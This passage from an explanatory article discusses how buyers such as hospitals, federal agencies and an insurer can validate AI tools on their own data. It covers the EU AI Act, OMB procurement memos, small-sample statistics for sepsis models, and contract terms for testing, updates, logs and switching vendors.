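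Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to measure accuracy on its own cases, so a deployer could read the declared figure, watch for obvious problems, and never learn its own error rate. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Those duties probably wouldn't help the insurer anyway, because the Act's introductory text includes software that classifies incoming documents among its examples of narrow procedural tasks, which generally aren't high-risk.

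American federal agencies have a more direct duty to test. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires them to test products "to the greatest extent practicable" when comparing offers. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate a system regularly once it is in use, for example every quarter. For any independent evaluation, an agency must use data it has chosen itself. The vendor should not have access to those data, which should be as similar as possible to the data in real use.

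This comes close to requiring local validation, with exceptions. An agency may let the vendor do the testing if it monitors the vendor closely and, where practicable, gets enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. Ontario's purchasing agency, which accepted notes that vendors produced offline, would have struggled to meet that condition. The memo also excludes national security systems and common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

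A companion memo, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), encourages agencies to test in real-world conditions and to check that vendors have not trained on the test data. For systems that strongly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, the memo requires agencies to test before use in a way that simulates the results they expect in practice, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*.

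GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that a third memo, from December 2025, instead requires agencies to obtain documents from AI vendors that include benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. These are vendor figures, not results on the agency's own cases. The memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), exempts language models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, but directs agencies to set up their own procedures for checking these models before use.

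In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI in medical devices in real use. The request doesn't require anyone to test. FDA rules also fall mainly on manufacturers, so hospitals usually have to decide for themselves whether to check how a device performs on their own patients.

### Who should do the testing

Some researchers want every site to test, and to keep testing. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in the title of a 2023 paper that external validation "should be replaced with recurring local validation". A test elsewhere may not be enough. In tests of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, hospitals needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases. A single local test also goes out of date when the patients or the software change.

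The main objection is that small hospitals can't do this well, even if they want to. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year, of which 40 involve sepsis, and its model catches 24 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true value could be anywhere from 45% to 74%. If the model got meaningfully worse the next year, the hospital probably couldn't tell. It would also need clinicians to decide which patients had sepsis, and it may have nobody who can do the analysis.

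Large hospitals can run short of cases too. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit at Stanford of a model that identifies patients who may need to discuss their future care. The team could match only 225 of 409 usable clinician judgements to the model's predictions and the patients' details. The model found 69% of the 99 patients whom clinicians had identified, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 77%. Results for several groups of patients were inconclusive because each was based on fewer than ten people.

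One option is for hospitals to pool their cases. Twenty similar rural hospitals would together have 800 sepsis cases a year and could measure sensitivity to within about three and a half percentage points. Richwine and colleagues mention a federal programme for rural health that could help such hospitals build their capacity to use AI. But a pooled result is an average, so one hospital with unusual patients or badly connected software could do much worse than the other 19 without anyone noticing. Pooling works best for questions that have the same answer at every hospital, such as whether a new version is better than the old one.

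The vendor could also refit the model to each site's data. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A model from the federal Medicare agency performed poorly in Maryland and Florida, but retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced bias between groups. Results still varied widely between hospitals, so refitting to a whole state may not be local enough. The buyer would still have to test the refitted model on cases the vendor never had.

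Everson and colleagues argue that while hospitals build their ability to oversee AI, its suppliers have more responsibility to make sure it is safe and effective. That is reasonable for a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year, but every hospital can do some checks that need few cases. It can confirm that all the inputs reach the model, count the alerts each week, and have a clinician look at the first 50. These checks won't give a precise error rate, but they would catch a fault like the seven missing inputs in the Boston kidney data.

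The insurer can't use the small buyer's argument, because it has 100,000 documents a year and its own staff can decide the right folder for each one in a few minutes.

### Terms that a buyer can put in the contract

The federal memos don't bind private companies, but a company can copy their terms. The most useful term gives the buyer the right to test the tool on data that the buyer chooses and the vendor can't see. If the tool runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor has to receive the documents to sort them, so the insurer can withhold only the correct answers. The insurer then also needs a term like the one federal agencies must include, which permanently bars vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

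The contract should specify how many errors count as a failure, and in how large a sample. Suppose the vendor promises 96% accuracy on the insurer's own post, and the insurer may reject the tool if it misfiles more than 23 of 400 randomly chosen documents. A tool that is 96% accurate would fail this test only about 3% of the time, while one that misfiles 12.3% of documents would almost certainly fail. A vendor may have good reason to refuse such a term, since it hasn't seen the insurer's post, but if it does refuse, the insurer shouldn't plan its staffing around 96% accuracy.

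After that first test, promising a accuracy figure for each type of document is fairer to both sides than promising an overall one. If hard documents rose from 30% to 40% of the post and standard ones fell to 50%, overall accuracy would drop from 87.7% to 85.7% although the tool had not changed, and the vendor could reasonably refuse to pay for that. If the contract instead promised 98% for standard documents and 78% for hard ones, the vendor would break it only if accuracy fell below the figure for either type, whatever the mix. The insurer would have to sample each type separately to enforce this.

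Vought encourages agencies to link payment to performance, but warns them to check that the measure matches the result they want. An insurer that paid a bonus when reviewers made few corrections would also reward the vendor when tired reviewers missed errors. The bonus should instead depend on the tool's accuracy on the random documents that someone files from scratch each month.

The insurer needs advance notice of updates, with enough time to run its 400 documents through the new version before the vendor withdraws the old one. The federal memo suggests that vendors meet a performance standard before they release a new version, or go back to the previous one if the new version fails. Without a right to go back, the insurer might find that an update had made the tool worse and have to review more documents.

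The insurer also needs access to the tool's logs, including the version, chosen folder and confidence score for every document. It can't set a review threshold without the scores, or work out when a problem began without the version numbers. Federal contracts are not allowed to stop an agency from sharing test results internally. The insurer could go further and ask for the right to share its results with the vendor's other customers, which would help them as published studies have helped hospitals.

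A right to leave a vendor is of little use if switching is too expensive. Vought tells agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system, and to include terms that help them move to another vendor, such as the right to take their data in a usable form. The insurer could decide to stop if three months of random checks together show an error rate above the one it agreed to. It should also keep its filing rules, labelled documents and reviewers' corrections on its own computers, because it will need them to test the next vendor's tool.
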